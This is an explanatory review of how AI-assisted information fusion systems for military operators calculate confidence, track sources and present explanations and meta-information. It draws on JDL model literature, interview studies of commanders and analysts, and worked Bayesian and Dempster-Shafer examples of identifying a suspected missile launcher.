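# Explaining AI-Fused Information to Military Operators: Generated Explanations and Information About Information Quality

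## What information fusion produces and what an operator needs explained

Information fusion combines data from several sources into one estimate of what is there, what it is doing or what it may do next. Armed forces depend on it because every source has gaps. A radar can measure a vehicle's position and speed but not what kind of vehicle it is. A camera can show the kind, but cloud blocks its view. An informant may know whose vehicle it is but only roughly where it is. A decision-support system is software that combines such inputs to inform or advise the operator, the person who makes the decision and acts on the output.

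In the late 1980s a panel of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a committee that oversaw defence research for the US government, defined fusion in two long sentences that covered position, identity, situations, threats and the need for further sources. In *Evolution of the JDL Model*, Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023) prefer a shorter definition, "the process of combining data to estimate entity states", where an entity can be anything from a radio signal to a military formation. Under both definitions, fusion produces estimates, which can be wrong because the data were poor, the software combined them badly, or an enemy arranged for the data to mislead.

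### The levels of the JDL model

The same panel produced the model that most of the field still uses to divide up its work. Llinas, Bowman and colleagues (2004), in *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, trace its origin to confusion among researchers about what the parts of a fusion process were. The model sorts those parts into numbered levels, originally Levels 1 to 4. A revision in the late 1990s added Level 0, and Level 5 followed a few years later.

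| Level | What it deals with | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: signals | Patterns in raw sensor data | Software separates a radar echo from background clutter and so detects an object |
| 1: objects | The type, position and movement of one object | Software identifies the object as a missile launcher and tracks it |
| 2: situations | Relationships among objects | The launcher, other launchers and a fire-control radar together form an air-defence battery |
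| 3: impacts | Likely consequences, including threats | The battery can hit aircraft on a route planned for the next day |
| 4: the system itself | How well the fusion process is working | The track has become uncertain, so the software schedules another drone pass |
| 5: the user | What the human user sees and controls | The operator selects the battery's symbol and calls up the evidence behind it |

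The battery example comes from *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* (Steinberg, 2006), a keynote to a NATO meeting. Software that finds a radar and launchers close together can infer that they form a battery. Once it has identified a battery, it can also infer that there is a launcher nearby that no sensor has detected, so a symbol on the map may stand for something that nobody has observed.

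Steinberg also distinguishes Level 1 from the levels above it. Identification and tracking rely mostly on physical models, such as how a type of vehicle reflects radar or how fast it can turn. Assessing situations and threats relies mostly on models of how people and groups behave, which are much weaker. He adopts an analysis of threat as the product of capability, opportunity and intent, and sensors provide little direct evidence of intent. A system can explain "this is a launcher" by pointing to a shape in an image, but to explain "this launcher is about to fire" it has to justify a guess about somebody's plans.

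Steinberg et al. (2023) warn that the word "levels" can mislead because the numbering suggests steps that must be taken in order. Data may pass between any of the levels in any order. A machine-learning system may go straight from measurements to a judgement about the situation without first identifying each object. This makes the judgement harder to explain, since there may be no intermediate step ("first it found the radar, then the launchers") to report.

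Researchers have never settled the place of Level 5. Steinberg and colleagues credit it to Erik Blasch and his collaborators, who called it "user refinement" to recognize the role of human cognition in understanding information. Llinas and colleagues left it out in 2004 because it had not come into common use. Munir and colleagues (2021) define it as the adaptive control of who has access to information and how a display presents it to support decisions. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) goes beyond display. Its design for coalition forces requires the upper layers of a fusion system to accept knowledge from human experts and to generate explanations of the system's conclusions about the present and the future.

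### One vehicle, one symbol

Suppose a ground radar detects a vehicle moving along a road. A drone films the same road, and a video model trained to recognise types of vehicle classifies the vehicle as a missile launcher. A human report mentions a launcher in the district. The fusion system matches the three inputs to one another, combines them and places a single symbol on the operator's map, labelled "probable missile launcher".

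The operator can read little more than a position and a type from that symbol. The label does not show which sources contributed to it. All three may have contributed, or the radar may have supplied only the position and the video model everything about the type. The label also does not show how old each source's information is. The radar contact may be seconds old and the human report a day old, in which case the report may concern a vehicle that has since left.

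It is even harder to tell from a single label whether the sources agree. Three sources that each weakly support "launcher" can produce the same result as one that strongly supports it and another that counts against it, yet an operator would want to treat the two cases differently. One source may also repeat another. If the author of the human report had seen the video model's classification and passed it on, the operator has one piece of evidence that looks like two, and a system that counts it twice will be too confident. Only a record of provenance, meaning the sources and processing steps behind an output, would reveal the repetition.

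All of this depends on the matching step, in which the software judged that the three inputs concern the same vehicle. They support one another only if that judgement is correct.

Sources also differ in reliability, and friendly sources are not always more reliable than enemy ones. Steinberg points out in his keynote that an enemy radar reveals its identity and position whenever it transmits, usually with no intent to deceive, while partners may have their own agendas and commercial news may be biased. Decoys and deceptive jamming, by contrast, are meant to mislead. He concludes that a fusion system has to estimate the reliability of every source from all the information available to it.

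Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, put the whole chain into a formula. Write S for the true state of the world, D for the enemy's concealment and deception, R for the sensors and people who report, and F for the fusion software. The estimate S′ that reaches the user is then

S′ = F(R(D(S))).

They use the formula to argue that a test that compares S′ with S mixes the quality of the software with the skill of the observers and the deceiver. They therefore judged their system against human staff who worked from the same reports. The formula is also a good guide to what an operator might need explained. A mistake in the label "launcher" may have entered at D, R or F, and no single kind of additional information covers all three.

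### Explanation and meta-information

Designers can offer two remedies. A generated explanation is an account of how the system reached its output, which software automatically presents as text, pictures or highlighted evidence. Meta-information describes the quality of the information, including its age, its certainty and the reliability of its source. In *Meta-information representation and communication*, Pfautz, Roth and colleagues (2007) call these properties qualifications of information, give pedigree, recency and uncertainty as examples, and hold that people in complex work reason about them alongside the information itself. Metadata is a narrower term for qualifications of raw data, such as a sensor's error range. In the formula, an explanation is mainly about F, and meta-information is mainly about what R delivered and how much D may have degraded it.

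A display can explain a classification without describing the quality of the information behind it, and vice versa. It might outline the part of the drone image that led the video model to apply the label "launcher", but omit that the image dates from the previous evening. Or it might show that the image is recent, the camera is working properly and the model's confidence is high, but not what in the image produced the classification.

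Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, describe two cases that show why an operator may want both an explanation and a confidence score. An analyst watches an area through a camera whose images go to a vehicle classifier. In one case, the explanation shows that the classifier based its answer on the vehicle's camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that this enemy paints several patterns on all its vehicles, and concludes that the classification may be mistaken. A confidence score alone might not have helped, because the vehicle looked much like those in the training data and the classifier could have given a wrong answer with high confidence.

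In the other case, the enemy has introduced a new pattern, absent from the training data. The useful signal here is high epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data. (Its counterpart, aleatoric uncertainty, arises when an image resembles the training images but does not contain what would tell one type from another.) An explanation on its own could do harm in this case, because the image is so far from the training data that the features the explanation picks out may mean nothing. Tomsett and colleagues admit that the scenario is somewhat contrived, and it is an argument rather than an experiment, but it shows that explanations and uncertainty estimates catch different errors.

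Explanations and meta-information overlap somewhat. A list of contributing sources, for example, helps show how the system produced its output and also helps an operator judge the output's quality. Such information serves as an explanation when the operator wants to know why the system reached its conclusion, and as meta-information when the operator wants to know how much to rely on it.

### Operators, analysts and commanders

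How much of either a person can absorb depends on the job. An operator works with the display as events unfold and has to track the symbol, report it or pass it on as a target. Often there is only time for a glance and perhaps one further question.

An analyst studies the evidence behind the symbol. *One decade of the Data Fusion Information Group (DFIG) model* (Blasch, 2015) lists three parts of that work: querying large stores of data, condensing the results into a report, and interpreting them with context that the data do not contain. Analysts can often go back to the original image or report, so a long explanation may suit them even if it would be useless to an operator.

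Between 2004 and 2006 Kott and Milks ran a series of computer wargames in which an officer led a simulated infantry company through a city against a team of retired officers playing insurgents. In half of the games a fusion system replaced the commander's four human assistants. The commander gave orders almost without pause, with lulls of two to five minutes, and called up the system's estimate of the enemy every 5 to 15 minutes with a single click. The games took place in comfortable conference rooms and did not try to reproduce the stress of battle, so commanders in combat probably have less attention to spare. A commander's role is to decide what the force will do, but one who reads the fused picture without a staff, as in these games, is also an operator.

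Tomsett and colleagues add a difficulty that affects all three. People normally learn when to trust a tool through long use. In a quickly formed coalition, they may be using another country's software on data unlike those in their training, with no chance to learn where it tends to fail.

### Calibration and reliance

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the outputs it marks 80% turn out to be right. Calibration describes many outputs taken together, so it does not tell the operator whether the output for the vehicle on the screen is right. A system that was well calibrated on data from an earlier operation may no longer be so when the terrain changes or the enemy repaints its vehicles.

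Appropriate reliance means that a person follows advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Much of the literature calls the process of achieving this "trust calibration", which is easily confused with the calibration of the system. Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its quality warrants, as when an operator accepts the label "launcher" although the drone image plainly shows a fuel truck. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting automated advice that should be followed, perhaps because the system recently made a memorable mistake.

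An operator can trust a system the right amount on average and still do worse than the system alone. If a system is right 80% of the time and an operator accepts 80% of its outputs at random, the operator will correctly accept 64% of the outputs and correctly reject 4%, for a total of 68%. Accepting every output would have scored 80%. To do better than the system alone, the operator needs a way to tell its good outputs from its bad ones, which is the practical reason for adding explanations and meta-information to the display.

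### Two questions for the evidence

Whether the additions deliver this depends on two things that researchers have to test separately. One is whether the features an explanation highlights, or the reasons it lists, are what in fact produced the output. This is usually called faithfulness, and researchers study it by running tests on the machine. Defence researchers have given reasons to doubt that explanations are faithful. Tomsett and colleagues note that many explanations generated after the fact for neural networks are difficult to validate and that some fail basic checks. In *Information Fusion for Defence*, an opinion essay, Koch (2024), the chief scientist of a German defence research institute, considers fusion by AI indispensable but full explainability impossible to deliver. In his view, explanation methods at best turn a black box into a grey one.

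The other question is whether the explanation helps the operator, which only experiments on people can settle. A faithful explanation can still fail, for example if it takes a minute to read and the operator has ten seconds. A false but persuasive explanation is worse than none, because it makes the operator more confident in a wrong label. Meta-information, such as a confidence figure or a source rating, should also be accurate, and people who see it should make better decisions than people who don't.

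## What commanders say they need to know about their information

Before researchers can test whether meta-information improves decisions, they need to find out which qualities of information matter to the people who decide. *The Role of Meta-Information in C2 Decision-Support Systems* (Pfautz, Roth and colleagues, 2006) draws on interviews with experienced practitioners in several fields of command and control (C2), the direction of forces by a commander.

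In all five kinds of work studied, people reasoned about the quality of their information. Intelligence staff weighed a source's credibility against the confidence the source expressed. A platoon commander planning a route for large vehicles might ask how recent a report of fallen power lines was. Managers of sensor fields needed to know each sensor's "health" and how often it reported. Army and Air Force staff considered the timing and severity of a storm before sending out a reconnaissance drone. Wildfire managers in the western United States had to judge whether a fire-spread model was valid before deciding whether to evacuate a town.

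The interviewers used two techniques. In the first, critical incident analysis, experts described real situations in which they had faced a difficult decision. In the second, experts helped write hypothetical scenarios full of sparse, noisy, conflicting or ambiguous data, and the interviewers then asked them what they would decide at various points and why. Sometimes the interviewers gave the same scenario to other experts to see what those experts found hard about it. Pfautz and colleagues don't report how many people they interviewed or how often each need came up, so the study is good evidence that particular needs exist but little evidence of how common they are.

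### From data to meta-information

The study's definitions of data and information depend on what someone uses a fact for. Data are the output of a person, a machine or both, whether processed or not, such as an acoustic sensor's reading of 34 decibels or John's statement that it is raining. Information is an input to a decision, so a report of strong crosswinds at a launch site is information to the commander who cancels a flight because of it.

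In the two examples of data, the metadata might be that the acoustic sensor has an error of ±0.2 decibels and that John has bad eyesight. A quality of information counts as meta-information only if it affects how a commander processes the information, understands the situation or makes decisions. If a commander sends a scout to confirm the enemy's position because the last report is 30 hours old, the age of the report is meta-information.

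Pfautz and colleagues illustrate the point with two people who receive identical readings from two sensors.

| | Sensor manager | Tactical commander |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sensor X reports 42.2 dB; sensor Y reports 32.1 °F | The same |
| Metadata | X has an error of ±0.4 dB; Y reports five times a second | The same |
| Information | Location, type and health of the sensors | Location, type and number of targets |
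| Meta-information | Accuracy and recency of the sensors' status | Health and coverage of the sensors; accuracy and recency of the target information |
| What the meta-information affects | Whether moving or reassigning sensors will work | Whether a target satisfies the rules of engagement |

Sensor health appears in both columns but in different rows. Suppose sensor Y is failing. The sensor manager has to decide whether to replace it, so the failure itself is the information the manager needs. The manager may also want to know how old the status report is, in case a technician has already fixed the fault. The commander is making a decision about targets, so the failure is a reason to doubt the target count. Coverage matters to the commander in a similar way, because a map showing no targets means little if no sensor covers the area.

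One fixed set of qualifiers attached to a reading therefore cannot serve everyone. The ±0.4 decibel figure is accurate and available, but a commander can't use it until someone works out what it implies about the target. Pfautz and colleagues recommend starting from the decision and working back to the data. That limits the metadata a system has to store, which could otherwise grow without end, and can also reveal a need that no existing sensor meets.

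### Is uncertainty enough?

Most research before Pfautz and colleagues dealt only with uncertainty. They treat uncertainty as one kind of meta-information among several, and ask whether people reason about how recent information is in the same way as they reason about how certain it is. They leave the question open, but a partial answer is possible.

Recency is the harder case for their view, because a commander can often convert a report's age into a probability. If a launcher was certainly at a crossroads an hour ago, and launchers of that type stay put for an hour about half the time, there is about a 50% chance that it is still there. But a report can also stand at 50% because the drone's image was blurred. The commander needs a newer sighting in the first case, where the probability will keep falling until there is one, and a clearer image in the second. Recency is thus a cause of uncertainty,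 and a display that shows only the final percentage omits information about the cause that the commander could have acted on.

Relevance, by contrast, can change without any change in the probability that a report is true. A report that a bridge has collapsed may be certainly true and still not matter to a commander who has no plan to cross it, but it becomes relevant if the plan changes. In the study's example, a commander is reading a ranked list of reports when an intelligence officer points out that one near the bottom affects how to interpret the others, so the commander reads them in a different order. Pfautz and colleagues argue that there was never any uncertainty about the order. The commander was uncertain which report would be most useful, but usefulness depends on the commander's goals as well as on the facts, so estimating whether a report is true is not enough to determine it.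 Their claim is therefore convincing for relevance but only partly convincing for recency.

### The types of qualifier

The interviews produced a list of nine types. The right-hand column below applies each one to the suspected missile launcher, which a radar, a drone and an informant have all reported.

| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristics of the source | Error rate, biases, record, direct observation or inference | The informant did not see the launcher but heard about it |
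| Characteristics that vary with conditions | Effects of time, place, weather or processing | The video model makes more mistakes at dusk |
| Uncertainty | Probability, confidence, accuracy, precision | The label carries a confidence of 80% |
| Ambiguity | Resolution and level of abstraction | The radar can say only "vehicle" |
| Information context | Support, contradiction or gaps in other information | A second drone saw a fuel truck there |
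| Source reliability | How dependable the source is | The informant's earlier reports were mostly right |
| Information credibility | How likely this particular report is to be true | The informant has never before identified a weapon |
| Relevance | Bearing on the mission or on current hypotheses | The launcher is within range of a planned flight |
| Temporal qualifiers | Age, delay, absence of an expected report | The drone's hourly update has not arrived |

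Pfautz and colleagues offer the list as a starting point for studying other jobs and do not claim that it is universal. The types overlap, since someone judging credibility will usually consider reliability, which depends partly on the source's error rate and record. Two entries are easy to overlook. One is a missing or degraded qualifier, such as an empty "confidence" field, which might mean that the software had no confidence in its answer or that nobody filled in the field. The other is uncertainty about the uncertainty, as when a system reports 80% but no one knows how it arrived at the number.

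### Three ways to go wrong

A commander may not notice a qualifier, for instance that a message from headquarters is old and may no longer be true. A commander or analyst may notice the qualifiers but process them wrongly, for instance by failing to combine the reliability of a source with the credibility of its message into a sensible overall level of confidence. Someone who understands each report may still fail to use the qualifiers when putting several reports together. In the launcher example, this would mean giving the radar, the drone and the informant equal weight.

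These failures need different remedies. A brighter symbol might help a commander notice that a message is old, but it would not help with combining reliability and credibility. Pfautz and colleagues suggest having the software do that by calculating a confidence value from several qualifiers. They also want systems to explain how and why they produced a piece of information, and to help people compare reports of differing quality. In their presentation of the work, they add that software can make the same three errors as people.

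The study describes the failures but doesn't count them, and most of its examples are things that a commander "may" do. The evidence is strongest for the difficulty of combining reports. Pfautz and colleagues cite laboratory work by Wickens, Pringle and Merlo (1999), who found that people have trouble giving sources of differing quality the right weight.

### Why not show everything?

Even if commanders need nine types of qualifier, they might miss some of them on a display that always shows all nine. On a map with 20 symbols, even one item of each type per symbol would add 180 items. Pfautz and colleagues warn that presenting meta-information in all circumstances can overload people, who then fail to notice or use it.

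They advise showing qualifiers selectively, especially when a decision is close or the risks of the alternatives are high. Suppose a commander may strike only if the identification is at least 90% certain. If it is 50% certain, the age of the drone image does not affect the decision, because the commander will not strike anyway. If it is 91% certain, the fact that the image is from the previous evening could be a reason to wait.

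The software can select which qualifiers to show only if it recognises a close decision, and it will miss one if its confidence is too high. If it reports 99% when the evidence justifies 85%, it will treat the decision as easy and hide the qualifier that might have exposed the mistake. Alternatively, users could call up qualifiers when they want them, as Pfautz and colleagues also recommend. But they acknowledge that Wickens and Yeh (1997) found a well-designed display that showed everything to be more efficient than one whose elements users controlled. Users would also have to suspect a problem before asking about it.

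Hammond's *Meta-Uncertainty and Its Implications for Military Communications*, a modelling study from Canada's defence research agency, gives another reason not to omit explanations and qualifiers. When a message arrives without an explanation, the recipient is unsure what it means as well as whether it is true. Hammond calls the doubt about meaning meta-uncertainty, and in two modelled scenarios it could make decisions worse. He proposes that recipients assign probabilities to the possible interpretations. The scenarios do not include human readers, who might be overloaded by extra information, so they do not refute the case for selective display.

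### What analysts and officials have asked for since

In later studies, researchers asked about artificial intelligence (AI) directly. In December 2022, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, published *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* after consulting people involved in the work. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the study found that technical explanations tended to focus on mathematics and recommended tailoring them to the reader, since a data scientist needs a different explanation from an analyst or an oversight body. Lead author Anna Knack described the problem as presenting "the right amount of technical information" about a model's performance.

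In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), CETaS then studied the senior officials who read intelligence assessments. It held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, and ran a tabletop exercise with 16 senior officials. The exercise was about election security and used invented outputs from a plausible machine-learning classifier. All the participants were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from interpretable sources. Only a minority wanted technical detail, such as how developers had trained and tested the model. Participants trusted AI more to identify events than to establish causes, which resembles Steinberg's distinction between recognising an object and judging what someone intends to do with it.

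Hughes and colleagues propose condensing the qualifiers at each step as information passes from analyst to official. The analyst sees error rates and the origin of the training data, reduces them to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then merges those two into a single rating of "statistical confidence". One interviewee said that a report had "gone wrong" if it required any skill to interpret. Merging saves the official from having to combine qualifiers but hides why a rating is low, which may determine what to do next. The proposal partly makes up for this by keeping further detail available on request. An interviewee in the study also warned that detail about one tool may lead decision-makers to give that tool more weight and neglect other sources.

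Analysts seem to want more of the reasoning than officials do. *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022) collected incidents in which people doing intelligence work gained or lost trust in an AI system, and found that explainability and performance were the most prominent factors. The analysts in *Requirements Elicitation for Memory Preserving User Interfaces* were open to an AI teammate as long as they could see the relevant information and had a chance to understand the AI's reasoning.

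Recent studies of civilian work had similar findings. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), 24 cybersecurity practitioners called a confidence score on its own "helpful but insufficient", especially for ambiguous or high-risk alerts. They liked short explanations that they could expand for more detail, and counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the system to reach a different answer. They found written reasons quick to read, but several hesitated to trust them. The fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) wanted explanations of the AI's uncertainty as well as its verdicts, and some were using several AI tools to resolve conflicting uncertainty scores.

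People in these jobs want to know what a judgement is based on as well as how confident the system is. Those who were asked about detail mostly preferred to have it available without having to read it every time. There is less agreement on how much technical detail to provide. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), a survey about an assistant for avoiding collisions at sea, found that trust in the assistant stayed stable across scenarios while ratings of its explanations varied more, which suggests that how much detail to provide also depends on the situation.

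### What interviews cannot show

None of this shows that people decide better when they get the information they ask for. Pfautz and colleagues conclude that including meta-information can influence a commander's decision-making performance, but they did not measure whether decisions became more accurate. A commander who asks for the age of every report and gets it may feel better informed, and would probably praise the display in an interview, but may still take longer to decide and make the same mistakes as before.

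The choice of cases also affects the findings. People remember dramatic incidents more readily than routine ones, and Pfautz and colleagues built their scenarios around poor and conflicting data, where qualifiers were bound to seem important. Some samples are very small, such as the six analysts from Defence Intelligence in Britain studied in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021). Hughes and colleagues warn that the officials in their exercise may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. Their study also covered only strategic decisions, where people have far more time than an operator tracking a vehicle.

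Interviews reveal least about the first of the three failures, since people cannot describe a qualifier they never noticed. Studies of trust have a different gap, because they count an explanation as a success if it won an analyst's trust, whether or not the system deserved it. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a person's trust can depend on how other people interact with the system. An operator may therefore come to rely on a label because colleagues do, but sincerely believe that the explanation beside it was the reason.

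## How fusion systems calculate confidence and keep track of sources

Sensor readings and informants' statements rarely come with the qualifiers that commanders ask for, such as the "80%" beside a label. Software has to calculate that figure from the readings and statements, usually with Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability for revising an estimate when new evidence comes in.

### How three inputs become one percentage

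The rule is easiest to follow in terms of odds. Odds of 1:9 mean one chance for and nine against, which is a probability of 10%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The hypothesis is that the vehicle on the road is a missile launcher. The figures here are invented. One vehicle in ten on roads like this is a launcher, so the prior odds (the odds before any evidence about this vehicle) are 1:9. The radar cannot identify the vehicle, but it measures a slow, steady speed that 80% of launchers and 20% of other vehicles would show, which gives a ratio of 4. The video model correctly labels 90% of launchers as launchers and wrongly labels 10% of other vehicles as launchers, which gives a ratio of 9.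 Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 4 and then by 9 gives odds of 4:1, or a probability of 80%.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1:9 | 10% |
| Radar | 4:9 | 31% |
| Radar and video | 4:1 | 80% |
| Radar, video and an independent human report (ratio 3) | 12:1 | 92% |
| Radar, video and a human report that repeats the video | 4:1 | 80% |
| Radar, and video outside its training conditions (ratio 1.5) | 2:3 | 40% |

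The human report has a ratio of 3 if an informant would report a launcher for 60% of launchers and 20% of other vehicles. Multiplying by 3 is correct only if the informant's mistakes are unrelated to those of the radar and the video model. If the informant simply passed on the video model's label, the report would be the same whether or not the vehicle was a launcher, so its ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 80%. Software with no record of the report's source would still multiply by 3 and display 92%.

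Partial dependence gives a result in between. If there is an even chance that the informant repeated the label, the probability of the report is 80% if the vehicle is a launcher (the average of 100% and 60%) and 60% if it is another vehicle (the average of 100% and 20%). The ratio is 1.33, and the resulting probability of a launcher is 84%.

The last row of the table concerns conditions. Suppose the developers trained the video model on summer footage, but it is now snowing and the model labels 60% of launchers and 40% of other vehicles as launchers. Its ratio falls to 1.5 and the correct probability of a launcher falls to 40%, so "probable launcher" is the wrong label. The software will keep displaying 80% until somebody changes the ratio. If nobody knows how much the snow affects the model, the calculation supports only a range from 40% to 80%.

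The result also depends on the prior. If only one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, the same radar and video evidence gives 27%. An operator given only "80%" cannot tell whether the figure comes from strong evidence or from an assumption that launchers are common in the area.

### From a probability to a label

NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), since replaced by a newer edition, standardised this kind of calculation for identifying military targets. Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* explains how Airbus's defence division implements and extends the NATO process.

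Each source makes a declaration, such as "launcher". The software looks it up in a table that lists how probable that declaration is for every type of object the source can distinguish. One source may distinguish types of ship and another only whether a transponder is working, so the software converts the resulting likelihoods into a common set of categories, such as own, enemy and non-aligned forces. It then multiplies the likelihoods from all the sources and applies a prior, called the Force Mix Ratio, which is how likely each category is expected to be in the area relative to the others.

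The software recommends the identity with the lowest expected loss, which is not always the most probable one. It calculates expected loss from a table that sets out how serious each possible mistake would be. Suppose calling a civilian truck "hostile" has a loss of 10 and failing to call a launcher "hostile" has a loss of 1. If the probability that the vehicle is a launcher is 80%, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for applying the "hostile" label and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for withholding it, so the software withholds it. The recommendation changes at a probability of about 91%. The informant's report could therefore change the label to "hostile", because counting it as independent evidence raises the probability to 92%.

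Bodenmüller's design includes separate loss tables for changes such as a move from peace to a state of tension. The label on a vehicle can therefore change even when no sensor has detected anything new, and an explanation that lists only the sensor evidence would leave out the reason. Stroscher and Schneider's *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* describes a prototype they built on a draft of the NATO standard. The prototype was meant to give operators a recommendation and any explanation they might want.

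Bodenmüller also argues that allied systems should exchange likelihoods instead of final identities. A system that receives only a final result cannot assess what it was based on. With the likelihoods, it can apply its own prior. For example, a partner's likelihood ratio of 36 gives a probability of 80% where one vehicle in ten is a launcher and 27% where one in a hundred is. But exchanging likelihoods does not prevent double counting unless each one is labelled with its source. If a station sends its ratio of 36 to a partner, receives it back and treats it as new evidence, the odds rise from 4:1 to 144:1, and the probability from 80% to 99%.

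### When sources disagree

Multiplying the ratios hides disagreement between sources. Three ratios of about 3.3 give a product of about 36, and so do a ratio of 72 and an opposing ratio of 0.5. Bodenmüller's software therefore compares the sources in pairs before combining them. It flags a pair if a category is very likely according to one source and very unlikely according to the other, or if the two strongly favour different categories. For long lists of categories, it also measures the overall distance between the two sets of likelihoods. After combining the evidence, it compares the result with the prior in a similar way, and can alert the operator when the evidence appears to strongly identify something that nobody expected to find there.

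Dempster-Shafer theory, the main alternative to Bayesian fusion, expresses disagreement as a number. A source distributes a total belief of 1 among the possibilities but may leave some of it uncommitted. For example, a video model might assign 0.8 to "launcher" and leave 0.2 uncommitted. The uncommitted 0.2 could belong to any of the possibilities, which is different from assigning 0.2 to "not a launcher". The belief in "launcher" is 0.8, and its plausibility, which includes all belief that does not contradict it, is 1.

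Belief functions represent ignorance differently from a Bayesian prior, as Farrell (2022) explains in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*. With no information about which of four types a vehicle is, an even prior gives each type a 25% probability, while a belief function assigns all belief to the set of four without dividing it among them.

Now suppose a second drone assigns 0.7 to "truck" and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. Dempster's rule combines the two sources by multiplying every pair of values:

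| | Second drone: truck (0.7) | Second drone: uncommitted (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Video model: launcher (0.8)** | Conflict: 0.56 | Launcher: 0.24 |
| **Video model: uncommitted (0.2)** | Truck: 0.14 | Uncommitted: 0.06 |

The vehicle cannot be both a launcher and a truck, so 0.56 of the belief falls on an impossible combination. Dempster's rule discards this 0.56 and divides the remaining values by 0.44 so that they add up to 1 again. This step, called normalisation, gives about 0.55 for "launcher", 0.32 for "truck" and 0.14 uncommitted.

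An operator who sees only 0.55 might assume that the evidence is weak. A single blurred image could produce the same three values with no conflict, and in that case the operator should get a clearer image. A conflict of 0.56 points to a different problem. One of the drones may be mistaken, the two may have filmed different vehicles, or the vehicle may be neither a launcher nor a truck. Another image from the same drone would not settle which. The operator should first check whether both drones filmed the same vehicle, but will only know to do so if the display shows the conflict as well as the 0.55.

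### What to do with the conflict

Farrell uses Lotfi Zadeh's well-known example to argue against normalisation. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient's headaches come from migraine and gives stroke a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure that the cause is an allergy and also gives stroke 1%. Stroke is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, so after normalisation it receives 100%. Multiplying and normalising the probabilities, as in Bayesian methods, gives the same result.

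Farrell prefers the transferable belief model, which keeps the conflict as belief in "none of the above". In the doctors' case, this gives 0.01% for stroke and 99.99% for something neither doctor considered. He argues that a system for identifying targets needs this option because its list of possible types may be incomplete.

High conflict may also arise because one of the doctors is wrong, even if the list is complete. Source discounting, the usual way to allow for this, moves part of a source's belief to "uncommitted" according to how unreliable the source is. If each doctor has a 10% chance of being unreliable, normalisation gives about 47% each to migraine and allergy and 1% to stroke, and leaves 5% uncommitted, which shows that the absurd result came largely from treating both doctors as infallible.

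Farrell's model also discards the conflict when choosing an action. It converts beliefs into probabilities by sharing uncommitted belief equally among the possibilities and dividing out the conflict. This gives 61% for "launcher" in the drone example and 100% for stroke in the doctor example, the answer the model was meant to avoid. Measuring the conflict therefore protects the user only if the display shows it beside the final probability.

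Other rules give other answers for the same two drones:

| Method | Launcher | Truck | Uncommitted | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.14 | Removed |
| Transferable belief model, before the decision | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Transferable belief model, as probabilities | 0.61 | 0.39 | None | Removed |
| Proportional redistribution of the conflict | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.06 | Shared out |
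| Farrell's rule for doubtful matches | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |

The proportional rule divides the 0.56 between "launcher" and "truck" in the ratio 0.8 to 0.7, because those were the conflicting beliefs. Blasch, Jøsang and colleagues favour a version of this rule in *URREF Self-Confidence in Information Fusion Trust*. They also point out that results from Dempster's rule are not compatible with probabilities understood as frequencies, so an operator should not take 0.55 to mean that such labels are right 55% of the time. Farrell uses the rule in the last row when the software cannot tell which vehicle the evidence belongs to. That rule assumes only that at least one source is reliable, and the result here is only "launcher or truck".

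Costa, Jousselme and de Villiers (2018), introducing a special issue of the *Journal of Advances in Information Fusion*, found that for systems that assess situations and threats, there is no consensus on which theory or fusion rule to use, or on the criteria for judging them. The opening paper of the same issue reports that systems for detecting and tracking objects tend to rely on probability theory alone, since they usually have enough data for statistical models. Even for identification, the choice of method is not settled. Peri, in *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion*, describes a test system that used both Bayesian and evidential methods to identify types of aircraft.

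Discounting sources for unreliability matters at least as much as the choice of combination rule. If the second drone is only 50% reliable, its belief in "truck" falls from 0.7 to 0.35, the conflict drops to 0.28, and Dempster's rule gives "launcher" 0.72 instead of 0.55. That change is larger than the difference between Dempster's rule and proportional redistribution. Yet Gutiérrez, Rampérez and colleagues (2022) reviewed the literature in *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* and found that researchers using Dempster-Shafer theory had weighted their sources only in ad hoc ways.

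### Uncertainty about the probability itself

A video model may have been right for 8 of the last 10 vehicles it labelled "launcher", or for 800 of the last 1,000. Both records give an estimated probability of 80%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94% with 10 cases and from about 77% to 82% with 1,000. A commander who may strike only if the probability is at least 75% could act on the longer record but would have little basis for acting on the shorter one.

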